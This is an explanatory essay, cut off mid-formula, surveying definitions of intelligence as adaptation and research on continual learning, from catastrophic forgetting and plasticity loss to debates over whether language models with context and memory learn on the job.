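Pei Wang, a computer scientist at Temple University, had been developing a different definition of intelligence as learning since the 1990s. *On Defining Artificial Intelligence*, his 2019 paper, defines intelligence as adaptation "with insufficient knowledge and resources". He wanted a working definition to guide research, and judged candidates by their similarity to ordinary usage, exactness, fruitfulness and simplicity.

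His definition requires a system to be finite, to work in real time and to be open to new kinds of task. A doctor in an emergency department works under all three constraints. She can remember only so much, patients arrive while she is busy with others, and some have illnesses she has never seen. A correct diagnosis may be useless if it comes too late. She cannot consider every possibility, so she uses past experience to decide where to spend her time.

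Even if she cures the patient, Wang holds that her knowledge and time were insufficient when she started, and that his assumption concerns a system's general situation rather than each task. For him, the opposite of intelligence is an ability that never changes, like instinct in animals or ordinary computation in machines. He accepts that a fixed procedure is simpler and more efficient than intelligence in a stable environment, and that neither works in a completely unpredictable one.

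Wang acknowledged in 2022 that his definition overlaps with Chollet's, but time has a different role in each. Chollet's formula counts information, and he mentions speed, computation and energy only as possible additions. A program that needed three examples and a month of computing to solve a small puzzle could do well on Chollet's measure, but Wang would fault it for ignoring time limits. Wang also counts a change as adaptive if past experience justified it, even if the future turns out differently and the change makes things worse. This is fair to a system with bad luck, but it makes testing harder because results are easier to see than justifications.

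Crosby and Shevlin (2020), in *Defining Artificial Intelligence*, agree with much of this but argue that Wang leaves out two kinds of intelligent system, which they call the Resilient Expert and the Fragile Genius. A Resilient Expert has so much knowledge, and so many backup methods, that it hardly ever runs short of either. Bees come close to this in navigation, using landmarks, the position of the sun, the polarisation of light on cloudy days and a running record of their own movements. A Fragile Genius is brilliant at something complex but copes badly with uncertainty, like a composer of great symphonies who cannot reliably feed himself. Crosby and Shevlin think most people are partly like the composer, since few could find food or build a shelter without the culture around them. They think the definition should give some weight to the difficulty of the tasks a system can solve.

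The composer seems the weaker of Crosby and Shevlin's two cases. No procedure guarantees a great symphony, so he works with insufficient knowledge whenever he writes one, and Wang could call him highly adaptive in music and poorly adaptive elsewhere. The Resilient Expert is harder for Wang to accommodate. He can say that a bee's skill covers only navigation, but the Resilient Expert has ample knowledge in every domain, and Wang's definition seems to deny that it is intelligent.

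### The artificial scientist

Bennett (2025), in *What the F*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?*, starts from Wang's idea and rejects both Chollet's measure and Legg and Hutter's because they treat intelligence as a property of software alone. A program that makes one robot walk may make another with longer legs fall over, and whether walking counts as success depends on the surroundings and on what people wanted. Since changing the body or the environment can change the outcome, Bennett thinks claims about the software alone are pointless.

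He instead compares whole systems, including their hardware and environment. One system is more adaptable than another if it can complete every task the other can, and some further tasks. He defines an AGI as a system that adapts at least as generally as a human scientist. Such an "artificial scientist" would have to plan useful experiments, learn about cause and effect, and balance gathering knowledge against using it.

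The comparison often can't rank one system above another, because each may do something the other cannot. Bennett says the comparison covers how fast a system adapts and how much energy it uses, but that is true only if the tasks include limits on both. Without such limits, it ranks systems by what they can complete, as a performance definition does.

Bennett also says that Chollet equates simplicity with generality. This seems unfair, since Chollet argues that the simplest rule consistent with the data succeeds only when the test requires no generalisation. Bennett takes a similar position, recommending the hypothesis that rules out the least while still meeting the requirements. He reports that in experiments on very small binary arithmetic problems, this raised the rate of generalisation by 110% to 500% compared with choosing the simplest hypothesis.

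### Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence

Goldfeder and colleagues propose replacing the concept of AGI with Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence, the ability to learn to exceed humans at any task humans can do and to learn useful tasks that humans cannot do. They measure it by how quickly a system learns. They expect specialized systems to do best, so they argue against using the same AI to fold proteins and do laundry.

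They set three criteria for a definition meant to guide the field. The goal must be feasible, there must be a clear way to measure progress, and the definition must be consistent, so that anything it calls "general" really is general. They reject Chollet's definition as inconsistent because he describes human intelligence as general only "in a limited sense". This objection is weak because "general" can apply within a limited scope. A general hospital, for example, treats only people. Chollet's definition also requires an examiner to state the scope, so readers know how limited the generality is.

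Intelligence is harder to measure under Goldfeder and colleagues' own proposal than they suggest. The proposal covers tasks outside the human range only if these have "utility", which they do not define. They say the choice of meaning hardly affects their argument, but an examiner cannot choose the tasks without it. A designer can also make a system learn a task faster by building in prior knowledge. In the worked example, the fast learner with a head start finishes in five lessons and the plain fast learner in ten. A speed test therefore ranks the learner with the head start first, while Chollet's formula ranks it second. The complete system needs no lessons and would beat both on speed. To avoid this, Goldfeder and colleagues would have to test systems on tasks that are equally new to all of them, which brings back the problem of measuring priors.

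### Are humans general?

The case against "general" depends on the claim that humans are specialists. Goldfeder and colleagues point out that walking seems easy and chess hard because evolution prepared people for walking but not for chess. For computers, chess is easy and walking is hard, an observation known as Moravec's paradox. In December 2025 Hassabis replied to Yann LeCun, one of the paper's authors, that brains are "extremely general", and Musk agreed with Hassabis. Goldfeder and colleagues describe this argument as comparing the brain to a Turing machine, an idealised computer with unlimited time and memory.

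This is partly right, since a patient person with unlimited paper can carry out any program step by step. But a cheap laptop with unlimited storage can do the same, and nobody calls it generally intelligent for that reason. Discovering a program is harder than carrying one out, but a learner with unlimited time could try every possible program until one fitted the data. Wang's definition rules out the conditions that Hassabis adds, because Wang sees intelligence as what a system needs when time and memory are short.

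Goldfeder and colleagues reply that real brains can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems, but this is true of every finite system, including the one they hope to build. Most of the problems brains can't handle have no pattern to learn, as with the no-free-lunch theorem, so failing to learn them is hardly a limitation.

Chollet has better evidence. People shown a small number of points on a map quickly find a route through all of them that is close to the shortest. When asked for the longest route, they do worse than a simple rule of always going to the farthest remaining point. The two problems are almost identical mathematically, so people seem to rely on perception suited to finding their way rather than on a general method for routes. They are also good at packing shapes in two dimensions, worse in three and almost unable to do it in four. Chollet compares this with physical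 fitness, since human bodies evolved for the savanna and can also swim lakes and climb Everest, but cannot survive on Venus.

This evidence favours Goldfeder and colleagues' view of what unaided people can do. It doesn't show that human ability is narrow by any practical standard, since people learn piano, algebra and thousands of trades, none of which humans evolved to do. The answer also depends on whether tools count as part of a person's ability. Hardly anyone can multiply two ten-digit numbers mentally, but most adults can do it on paper. Chollet accepts that tools and cooperation extend human abilities, but he thinks they do so only gradually and never make those abilities universal.

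### The system that already knows everything it needs

The complete system in the table illustrates the main objection to learning definitions. It passes the test without any lessons, but Chollet's formula gives it a score of zero. Chollet accepts this, writing that a system able to perform well from the start "would score poorly". With the scope limited to medicine, a gifted student would score high when she entered medical school and close to zero when she graduated, because the tasks would no longer be new to her. Most people would say that she had become more capable and no less intelligent.

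Chollet can reply that the examiner should give the graduate something new to learn. His formula barely penalises knowledge that is irrelevant to a task, so her medical training would hardly lower her score on a navigation test, for example. Likewise, a very knowledgeable machine would score low on tasks it has already mastered but might score high on others. This reply works only if the examiner can still find valuable tasks that the machine has not mastered. If the scope contains none, the machine scores zero whatever it could have learned, and that score reflects the choice of tasks more than the machine.

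A different reply, which Wang proposed in 2022, is to measure a system's skill at a given time, S(t), separately from the rate at which that skill grows, S′(t), instead of covering both with one number. He calls the first "skill" or "expertise" and reserves "intelligence" for the second. He points out that the original intelligence quotient was also a kind of rate, since it divided a child's mental age by their actual age. High skill usually indicates fast learning in people, because they begin life with similar abilities, but not in machines, which can start at any level of skill.

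Measuring skill and growth separately answers much of the objection. The complete system would get full marks for skill and none for growth, and a buyer could decide which mattered. Chollet agrees that skill is the right measure when someone wants exactly one task done. Crosby and Shevlin would still disagree about the word "intelligent", because they think competence at hard tasks is part of what people mean by it. The rate of growth can also mislead, because a system that already has the highest possible score will show zero growth even if it would learn another subject quickly.

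Wang's definition also suggests why the complete system is a rare case. New diseases appear and laws change, so a system that knows everything it needs today will probably lack something next year. Its developers could keep updating it, but on Chollet's view, an update written by hand would reflect their intelligence rather than the system's. Wang finds a similar limit in much of machine learning, where a system's skill rises during training and then levels off. He reserves "adaptation" for learning that never stops.

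## Continual learning in machine learning research

Most machine learning research on continual learning, unlike Wang's, aims to get a neural network to learn a sequence of tasks without forgetting the earlier ones. *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* (van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi, 2024) describes this as learning incrementally from a non-stationary stream of data. Data are non-stationary if their character changes over time, such as when a network trained on pictures of cats starts to receive pictures of trucks. Learning is incremental if new knowledge adds to the old without overwriting it. This is the retention sense of "continual learning", but other researchers use the term for learning that never ends, whether or not the learner keeps what it knew before.

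### Why a network forgets

Training adjusts a network's weights to reduce its error on the examples it receives. If a network has learned one task and is then trained only on examples from a second, training no longer measures its error on the first. Weights that both tasks use therefore change to reduce error on the second task, even if this increases error on the first.

A model with only two weights can show the effect. It multiplies each of two inputs by a weight and adds the results, and both weights start at 0. In task one the inputs are 1 and 1 and the correct answer is 2, so training raises both weights equally until each is 1. In task two the inputs are 1 and 0 and the correct answer is 0. The model answers 1, so training lowers the first weight to 0. The second weight stays at 1 because its input was 0, so it contributed nothing to the error. The model now gets task two right, but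 its answer on task one has fallen from 2 to 1.

The model has the capacity for both tasks, since weights of 0 and 2 solve them perfectly. Training would approach those weights if it alternated between examples of the two tasks. According to van de Ven and colleagues, larger networks that forget the first task when they learn two in turn can also often learn both from mixed examples, so a lack of capacity does not cause the forgetting.

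In 1986 Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues guessed that such forgetting would be fairly mild, because the many small weight changes for a new task might cancel out in their effect on old ones. But in experiments by Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen in 1989, and by Roger Ratcliff in 1990, simple networks lost much of what they had learned from one set of data after even a little training on another. McCloskey and Cohen called this interference "catastrophic" because it was far worse than human forgetting.

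One remedy is to make important weights harder to change. Elastic weight consolidation, published in 2017, estimates how much each weight matters to earlier tasks and adds a penalty for moving it. In the two-weight model, a very strong penalty would hold both weights near 1, so the model would still get task one right but would never learn task two. Researchers call resistance to change "stability" and the ability to keep learning "plasticity", and they call the difficulty of having both the stability–plasticity dilemma. Another remedy, replay, mixes stored examples of old tasks, or imitations of them, into the training for a new one. Replay would lead the two-weight model to the solution that works for both tasks, but it requires more storage and computing.

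### Task known, domain changed, classes added

The same sequence of tasks can be easy or hard depending on what information the network is given when it is tested. Van de Ven and Tolias (2019), in *Three scenarios for continual learning*, demonstrated this with MNIST, a collection of 70,000 images of handwritten digits. They split it into five tasks of two digits each, first 0 and 1, then 2 and 3, and so on. They trained networks on these tasks in sequence, then tested them in three settings.

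If the task is known, the network receives each image along with the pair it belongs to, and only has to choose between those two digits. Learning the piano and then the violin is similar, because it is obvious which instrument to play. If the domain changes, the network doesn't receive the pair and has to classify the digit as the first or second of its pair, which here means even or odd. Learning to drive in different kinds of weather is similar. If classes are added, the network has to identify the digit out of all ten, which includes distinguishing a 0 from a 7 even though the two never appeared in the same task.

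| Setting | Question | Guessing | Trained on one task after another | Trained on all data so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task known | Which of these two digits is it? | 50% | 87.2% | 99.7% |
| Domain changed | Is it even or odd? | 50% | 59.2% | 98.4% |
| Classes added | Which of the ten digits is it? | 10% | 19.9% | 97.9% |

When classes are added, ordinary sequential training scores about the same as a network that recognises every 8 and 9 but also labels every other image 8 or 9. Elastic weight consolidation raised the score to 98.6% when the task was known, but only to 64.0% when the domain changed. Van de Ven and Tolias report that it failed completely when classes were added, and conclude that this setting seems to require replay.

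A claim to have almost eliminated forgetting can therefore be true without being very informative. When the task is known, a developer can train a separate network for each task, and none of these networks forgets anything because later training doesn't change them. Van de Ven and colleagues say the challenge in this setting is to do better than separate networks, for example by letting one task help with another while using fewer resources in total.

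The 2019 settings also assumed clear boundaries between tasks during training, which are rare in real life. *Three types of incremental learning* (Van de Ven, Tuytelaars and Tolias, 2022) extended these settings to gradual changes. Test conditions still varied, and *Dissecting Continual Learning a Structural and Data Analysis* (2023) found no single standard way to define a continual-learning setting.

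### Measuring what a learner keeps

Researchers measure retention by testing a network on every task after each stage of training. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato (2017), in *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning*, put the results in an accuracy matrix, in which R(i, j) is the accuracy on task j just after the learner has finished task i. With T tasks in all, they define:

Average accuracy = (1/T) × Σ R(T, i), summed over all T tasks

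Backward transfer = (1/(T − 1)) × Σ [ R(T, i) − R(i, i) ], summed over every task except the last

Average accuracy is the learner's mean accuracy across all tasks at the end of the sequence. Backward transfer compares its final accuracy on each earlier task with its accuracy just after learning that task. A negative number means the learner has forgotten something, and a positive one means later tasks improved its performance on earlier ones. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato also measure forward transfer, which is how much earlier tasks improve the learner's accuracy on a task it hasn't trained on yet.

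Suppose three learners take the same two tasks, and guessing scores 50% on each. Learner A trains in the ordinary way. Learner B barely changes its weights. Learner C keeps all its data and trains a new network from scratch on all of it whenever a task arrives.

| Learner | Task one, just after learning it | Task one, at the end | Task two, at the end | Average accuracy | Backward transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
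| A | 90% | 40% | 90% | 65% | −50 points |
| B | 60% | 60% | 55% | 57.5% | 0 |
| C | 88% | 88% | 88% | 88% | 0 |

Learner A ends up worse than guessing on task one, which can happen if task two has taught it to give the opposite answers. Learner B forgets nothing, but it started only 10 points above guessing on task one, and it gains just 5 points on task two. Its backward transfer is still as good as learner C's and far better than learner A's. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato would not prefer B to A on this basis, because they use transfer to choose between models with similar average accuracy, and A's average is higher than B's. Readers are more likely to be misled when a developer advertises "no forgetting" by itself.

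Average accuracy can mislead too. Van de Ven and colleagues compare a network that scores 0% on the first task and 100% on the second with one that does the reverse. Both average 50%, although the first network fails to retain what it learned and the other fails to learn the new task. They recommend also measuring a network's accuracy on each task just after it is trained on that task. By that measure, learner A is the best of the three, with 90% on both tasks.

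Learners much like B appear in real experiments. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato trained networks on 20 tasks, each using MNIST digits rotated by a different angle. Small separate networks, one for each task, had no backward transfer but reached an average accuracy of only 56%. A single network trained on the tasks in sequence averaged 53% and lost 8 points on earlier tasks. Their method, which stores some old examples and blocks any weight change that would increase the error on them, averaged 86% and gained 5 points on earlier tasks. More training on each task made the single network forget more. When it went through each task's data five times instead of once, its average fell to 43% and it lost 40 points on earlier tasks.

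Learner C has the best average of the three and forgets nothing, but neither formula accounts for the computation and storage it needs. If every task brings the same amount of data, ordinary training on ten tasks processes ten portions, while learner C processes 1 + 2 + … + 10, or 55. With a hundred tasks, ordinary training processes 100 portions and learner C processes 5,050. Learner C also has to store the data from every task.

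Some researchers rule out this kind of learner. In *Generative replay with feedback connections as a general strategy for continual learning* (2018), van de Ven and Tolias did not allow a model to store raw data. Yet van de Ven and colleagues report that companies often do what learner C does, periodically retraining whole networks from scratch on all their data even though this is expensive. The better objection to learner C is that it avoids the problem by using more resources, since it is hard to say that it fails at retention. A test can account for this only if it limits or reports the resources used.

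### A baseline that starts again from scratch

*GDumb* (Prabhu, Torr and Dokania, 2020) compared a scaled-down version of learner C with methods designed to prevent forgetting. The program keeps a small sample of the images it receives, with roughly equal numbers from each class. When a new class appears and the memory is full, it discards random images from whichever class has the most. When someone asks for predictions, it trains a network from scratch on the stored sample alone. Because it doesn't keep the weights from one training run to the next, it has no mechanism for protecting old knowledge in them.

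GDumb won most of the comparisons. With 500 stored MNIST images, less than 1% of the training set, it reached 91.9% accuracy in a classes-added test, while the best rival reached 87.6%. With 1,000 images from CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, it reached 61.3%, against 49.3% for the best rival. In one comparison, it trained in 60 seconds, while Lopez-Paz and Ranzato's method took 5,238 seconds on a better graphics card. The timing comparison somewhat favours GDumb because it trains only on request, and a user who wanted predictions after every new image would have to train a new network each time.

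GDumb did not always win, and dividing up the same photographs differently could reverse its ranking against another method. On CIFAR-100, a similar collection with a hundred classes, GDumb averaged 45.2% when the classes arrived in 20 groups, while a method called BiC averaged 63.8%. But when the networks started with 50 classes and received the others one at a time, GDumb scored 58.4% and BiC scored 47.1%.

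Prabhu and colleagues took their results as a sign that the popular tests were too simplified, since a method designed without regard to the tests' special features could beat methods built for them. They did not claim to have solved continual learning. Their conclusion seems right, at least for the tests with few classes. Protecting old knowledge may still be useful when there are thousands of classes, where a small balanced sample may not be enough, or when privacy rules prevent storing examples. *Random Representations Outperform Online Continually Learned Representations* (2024) took the criticism further, claiming that random features computed from raw pixels consistently beat the features that networks learn with methods for online continual learning, where examples arrive in a stream.

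### When the best agents never stop

In the retention sense of continual learning, learning can end. Once a network recognises all ten digits, it only needs to keep that ability. *A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Precup and colleagues, 2023) uses a different sense. In reinforcement learning, an agent learns from rewards in the same loop of actions and observations that Legg and Hutter used. The paper defines a reinforcement learning problem as continual "if the best agents never stop learning."

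They trace the idea to a thesis by Mark Ring. In later work Ring proposed a formal definition that put the emphasis on the environment. The agent receives only a stream of observations and has to do as well as it can, even if the environment is arbitrarily complex or its rewards change over time. Abel and colleagues keep this generality, but they make "continual" depend on what the best agents do. This requires an exact account of what it means for an agent to stop learning, which they build up from a few simpler terms:

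- A basis is a set of strategies for choosing actions. For a neural network, each possible setting of the weights could be one strategy.
- A basis generates an agent if the agent's behaviour always matches some strategy in the basis, and the choice of strategy can change with each new experience. A learning rule, such as ordinary training, makes the choice.
- An agent sometimes reaches the basis if there is at least one possible course of events after which it behaves like a single strategy in the basis forever. Otherwise it never reaches the basis.
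- A continual learning agent, relative to a basis, is one that the basis generates and that never reaches the basis.

A problem consists of an environment e, a measure of performance v, a set Λ of available agents, and a subset Λ_B, called a basis, that generates all of Λ. The problem is continual if no agent λ* in Λ that maximizes v(λ*, e) ever reaches Λ_B. In other words, every agent that settles on one strategy does worse than the best agents available.

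The first example from Abel and colleagues is a small grid world with ten versions, which differ in where the walls and rewards are. At every step there is a 0.001 chance of switching to another version, or about one switch every 1,000 steps, and the agent cannot see which version it is in. Each version has its own best strategy, so an agent that settles on one strategy will eventually be using the wrong one. The researchers ran two copies of a standard learning program in this world. One always adjusted its estimates by the same proportion after each experience, while the other made smaller and smaller adjustments until it effectively stopped. The copy that kept adjusting earned more reward on average over 250 runs, a result they describe as unsurprising.

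The definition excludes some problems that count as continual learning in the retention sense. If a single fixed classifier is optimal for a whole stream of images, the stream is not a continual problem relative to a basis that contains that classifier. The MNIST test with added classes seems not to qualify, since a network that recognised all ten digits would not need to change again. An agent can also meet this definition without retaining anything. In the grid world, an agent could forget each version when the world switched to another, then relearn it when it returned. It would do worse than an agent that remembered all ten versions, but it would never stop adapting.

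The main difficulty is that whether someone counts as a continual learner depends on the basis. Suppose a person carries an umbrella on cloudy days and leaves it at home on clear ones. If the basis contains only "always carry it" and "never carry it", the person switches between strategies forever and counts as a continual learner. If the basis also contains "carry it when it is cloudy", the person has followed one strategy all along and has learned nothing. Abel and colleagues prove that almost any continual problem stops being continual under some other basis.

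They reply that any definition of learning probably needs some arbitrary reference point, and that in practice designers choose the basis when they decide what kind of network to build. This answer is reasonable for designers but less helpful to outsiders who want to know whether somebody else's system is a continual learner, because they can disagree about the basis while agreeing on everything the system does. Chollet's formula has the same problem, since an examiner has to decide which part of a machine is the learner.

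Two other features limit the definition's use as a test. An agent that changed strategy on a fixed timetable, regardless of what happened to it, could qualify as a continual learning agent, because that part of the definition doesn't mention performance. A finite test also cannot establish that an agent will never stop adapting, though it can detect one that has stopped improving. Abel and colleagues prove that no general procedure can determine whether an agent will adapt forever, even from a full description of the agent and its environment.

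### Losing the ability to learn

Agents that must adapt indefinitely need networks that can still learn after thousands of changes. In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) found that standard networks often lose this ability. Their main experiment used 1,000 classes from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, with 700 images per class. They paired the classes at random, so one task might be to tell cats from houses and the next to tell stop signs from school buses. For each pair, they trained a network on 1,200 images, going through the set 250 times, and then tested it on 200 new ones. They then trained the same network on the next pair, continuing through 2,000 tasks.

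They measured the network's accuracy on each task only right after training on it, which is R(i, i) in the accuracy matrix, so forgetting could not lower the score directly. The tasks also did not become harder on average. A decline would therefore mean that the network was getting worse at learning.

The networks reached up to 88% accuracy on early tasks. Some improved at first, but all of those with ordinary training declined substantially. An earlier version of the study, *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2023), reports a fall from 89% on an early task to 77% on the 2,000th. That is about the level of a linear network, which has no hidden layers and only adds up weighted pixel values, so by the end a deep network's extra layers were of almost no use for learning a new pair.

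In a second experiment, Dohare and colleagues trained a network on five classes from CIFAR-100, then ten, and so on up to a hundred. They kept all the old images in the training data, which removed the usual cause of forgetting. After each addition, they compared the network with a new one trained from scratch on the same classes. The older network did better at first because its earlier training helped. After 40 classes it fell behind, and with all 100 its accuracy was 5% lower than the new network's. Learner C's habit of starting again therefore gives it a fresh capacity to learn each time, even though it looks wasteful.

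The loss can be much worse in reinforcement learning. A simulated ant-shaped robot had to walk as fast as it could on a floor whose friction changed every 2 million steps. With a standard training method, it did well until the first change and then kept getting worse. Even when the friction stayed constant, its performance improved for about 3 million steps and then collapsed, and after 20 million it failed on every attempt. In reinforcement learning, the agent's behaviour affects what data it gets, so the data can change even if the environment doesn't.

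In the declining networks, many units had become inactive or nearly identical, which left less variety for new learning to build on. Some popular training techniques made the problem worse, while penalties that keep the weights small often helped. Dohare and colleagues got the best results with a method they call continual backpropagation, which occasionally replaces the least-used units with new, randomly initialised ones. In the final layer of the CIFAR-100 network, it replaced about one unit every 200 updates. With this method the network no longer fell behind one trained from scratch, so the loss of learning ability results from standard training and is not an unavoidable property of neural networks.

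Remembering old tasks and staying able to learn new ones are therefore separate abilities. A network could get a perfect score on the ImageNet sequence even if it forgot each pair as soon as the next one arrived. A network with frozen weights would retain everything it had learned but have no plasticity. Learner B's drop from 60% to 55% could be an early sign of lost plasticity, but two tasks are too few to tell, since the second may have been harder.

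It is uncertain how far these results apply to much larger networks. Dohare and colleagues could not run such a systematic study on large language models, because a single training run would have cost millions of dollars. In their experiments with scrambled MNIST images, wider networks lost less plasticity than narrow ones, although even the widest lost some. They also say the loss may not occur when the number of tasks is small. *Predicting Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2026) takes a theoretical approach to the causes of plasticity loss and cites competing explanations based on dormant neurons, "spectral collapse", and curvature, or how sharply a network's error changes as its weights move.

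## Whether language models with memory learn continually

In 2025, people debating AI in public began to use "continual learning" more broadly, to mean learning on the job as a new employee does. Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers, helped spread this sense with a June essay on the website of his Dwarkesh Podcast (2025). He called the lack of such learning a "huge huge problem" and a major bottleneck on the way to AGI.

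### Learning as an employee does

Patel had spent about a hundred hours trying to make language models do small jobs for his podcast, such as tidying transcripts and picking out clips to post. He rated their work five out of ten, which he considered impressive. But a human editor who starts at that level improves by listening to criticism and noticing what the audience likes, while the models lost whatever they had picked up when a session ended. He expected less than a quarter of white-collar jobs to disappear if AI progress stopped at that point.

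Patel compared users who keep rewriting a model's prompt to a teacher who tries to teach the saxophone through written instructions. A student makes one attempt, and at the first mistake the teacher sends her away and writes down what went wrong for the next student. Nobody learns to play by reading the instructions, however good they become.

He set a demanding standard for success, giving even odds that by 2032 an AI would learn any white-collar job "as easily, organically, seamlessly, and quickly as a human". To learn continually in this on-the-job sense, a system has to improve from ordinary experience and feedback about as fast as a person does, and keep the improvement. A system that needed ten thousand corrections to learn one preference, and then never forgot it, would do well on the usual measures of forgetting but would learn too slowly to be a useful colleague.

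Two replies under the essay questioned how fundamental the problem is. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster, expected a solution by the end of 2028, because he thought AI systems would be speeding up AI research by then. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, argued that people learn on the job mostly by noticing what went well or badly and adjusting, which resembles reinforcement learning. He thought that models judge their own work less reliably than people do and learn less from each attempt, but that both are differences of degree. He also thought that the models of mid-2025 failed at most useful tasks for other reasons, such as getting confused.

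Heads of AI companies disagreed too, according to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*. Dario Amodei of Anthropic said in August 2025 that there was some evidence that continual learning was "not as difficult as it seems". Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, sided with Patel in an interview that the Dwarkesh Podcast published on November 25, 2025. He said that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". Poor generalization is different from forgetting, since a model could remember every correction and still fail to apply it to the next case. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, went further than Amodei and predicted that continual learning "gets solved in a satisfying way" in 2026.

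Others doubted that continual learning needed to be solved. Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI expected larger systems to become indistinguishable from human learners without a special method for it. Zvi Mowshowitz, in his long reply to Patel, *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, made the weaker claim that models could still transform the economy without continual learning. Patel answered the optimists in a December 2025 essay, which Grilo (2026) reposted as *Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*. He wrote that if a human-like learner were close, it would make little sense for companies to train so many separate skills into their models in advance. Chollet would count the result of that training as skill rather than intelligence.

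### A dispute about what the term includes

In November 2025, users of the Effective Altruism Forum argued about how much "continual learning" includes. The argument began under the post *AI won’t achieve general intelligence through scaling* (Bouchard, 2025), first titled "Frozen skills aren't general intelligence". Yarrow Bouchard argued that general intelligence requires learning quickly from little data. AlphaStar, a program that reached the top league of the video game StarCraft II, first imitated human games and then practised for the equivalent of 60,000 years. Even a person who played 16 hours a day from birth to age 35 would have practised for only 23 years, so Bouchard concluded that people learn the game more than 2,500 times faster.

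A commenter objected that the best-known arguments for early AGI already include continual learning as a necessary breakthrough. Whether this answers Bouchard depends on what "continual learning" means. If it includes learning from little data, their proponents have at least identified the problem. Otherwise, a future AlphaStar could learn continually and still need 2,500 times as much practice as its opponents.

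Bouchard quoted two definitions to support the narrow reading. One, from IBM, describes training a model on new tasks in sequence "while preserving previously learned tasks". The other, from a research preprint, describes acquiring and using knowledge throughout a system's lifetime, with catastrophic forgetting as the main obstacle. The reply was that these passages refer to adapting to changing situations with very little data, but neither passage limits the number of examples or requires success on unfamiliar cases. The preprint comes closest because it mentions coping with "real-world dynamics", though a system could do that by using a lot of data.

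So Bouchard is right about the quoted definitions, and technical usage hasn't changed much since. Feuerriegel (2026), in *Predictive maintenance in manufacturing*, uses "continual learning" for models that learn from new product configurations at Bosch while preserving their performance on earlier ones. The data cover 25 configurations over five years, and the problem doesn't require learning from only a few examples. Some researchers also measure forward transfer, but a learner that shows none can still meet the definition.

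The commenter had cited two other texts. *AI 2027*, a scenario by Kokotajlo and colleagues, uses the term "online learning". According to Kokotajlo's summary, developers in the scenario add a round of training every week and later every day, using more and more data from real work. That supports the commenter's claim that the scenario includes continual learning, but not in the wider sense, because the early stages rely on giving the AI more data rather than on the AI needing less. In the other text, the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Bouchard found only brief mentions of long-term memory, in a fictional story about an AI that already has it.

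The commenter's reading fits Patel's standard, which requires learning as quickly as a human. The two sides were using different senses of "continual learning", so someone may mistake progress in one sense for progress in the other. A method that stops forgetting would not meet Bouchard's objection or give Patel his editor.

### What a model can learn from its context

The first of five systems to compare is a model with frozen weights and a long context, which can improve during a session. When Patel wrote essays with a model, its first few paragraphs were bad, so he rewrote them and told the model what he had changed. Its next suggestions were good. This looks like learning from a little feedback, and it happened within minutes.

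The main argument for counting in-context learning as learning is that if behaviour improves with experience, it seems arbitrary to ask where the machine stores the change. Brockman called the choice between weights and a scratchpad a detail. How much of its earlier reasoning a model can keep may even affect its score on a test such as ARC-AGI-3. *Language Models Need Sleep* (Behrouz, Hashemi and colleagues, 2026) describes in-context learning as an efficient and successful form of continual learning, though the work it presents aims to overcome the limits of in-context learning.

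The limits on capacity, persistence and depth are better objections to the claim that language models with memory learn continually than the definition in Transformer's article, which says that learning is a change in the weights. That definition decides the question in advance, and it implies that Patel's co-writer learned nothing between the first paragraph and the fifth.

Some models can read about 2 million tokens (words or pieces of words) at once. An assistant that reads and writes 50,000 tokens each working day would fill such a context in 40 working days, well short of the six months that Patel would give a video editor to learn his preferences. A larger context would take longer to fill. The lack of persistence is a stricter limit than capacity, because the improvement disappears when the context is cleared, even if little of the context had been used.

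Depth concerns what a model can learn from reading alone. Behrouz and colleagues gave models in-context material on Manchu and Kalamang, two languages missing from their training, and then tested translation into English. In-context learning worked when the models studied one language at a time, but when they studied both in sequence before the test, performance fell sharply and they largely translated as if they had studied nothing. In another test, a model with about a billion weights solved none of eight held-out ARC puzzles by in-context learning alone, though other methods with the same model solved most of them.

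These benchmarks test learning after initial training, which is the subject of the dispute, but the models were small and the researchers were promoting a rival method. The results show that in-context learning can fail in the way the critics describe, but not how often it fails in the largest models of 2026.

### Notes and retraining

The second system works around the persistence limit by saving notes. Transformer compares a chatbot with such a memory to the hero of the film *Memento*, who cannot form new memories and tattoos clues on his body. Such notes can leave out needed information, as Patel found with Claude Code, a programming tool that summarises long sessions to save space. It would sometimes undo an improvement that he and the model had worked out together, because the summary left out the reason for it.

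How serious this is depends on the job. A note that a client hates exclamation marks will improve every later letter to that client, and it would be odd to deny that the system has learned something. A note on how to time a joke will help much less. *Continual Learning*, an essay that discusses current models' score of zero for long-term memory storage in Hendrycks and colleagues' profile, distinguishes storing experiences from learning from them. A robot with good notes would know which plants it watered last week, but to learn from those notes it would also have to work out that the plants by the window need more water.

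In the third system, the developer periodically retrains the model. This can change skills that can't be written down in notes, and replaying old training data limits forgetting. A method called low-rank adaptation needs less computing power because it leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of extra ones. Transformer compares this to putting a sticky note in a cookbook. The method works for small changes but not for large ones.

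Retraining usually serves all users at once, so it won't teach a model what one podcast host likes. Some companies now offer retraining for individual clients. Inc. Russia reports that Trajectory, a start-up, connects open models to a client's software, collects feedback on the models' work and automatically retrains them on it, with people still in control of the process. One client, Harvey, uses it to teach models the finer points of contract analysis. Whether such a model learns continually depends on whether the retraining software counts as part of the learner.

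Developers also have reasons to keep weights frozen. A model that updated itself after every conversation would learn from malicious users as well as helpful ones, and developers would have to test a program that kept changing.

### Google's sleep method

Behrouz and colleagues want a model to move what it has picked up in its context into its weights. They build on Nested Learning, a design that Google researchers published in November 2025, in which different parts of a network change at different rates. An ordinary language model has only the two extremes. Its attention layers, which draw on the context, take in something new with every token and lose it all at the end, while the layers that hold knowledge from training never change. Nested Learning replaces the second kind with a chain of blocks:

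y_t = MLP_k( … MLP_2( MLP_1(x_t) ) … )

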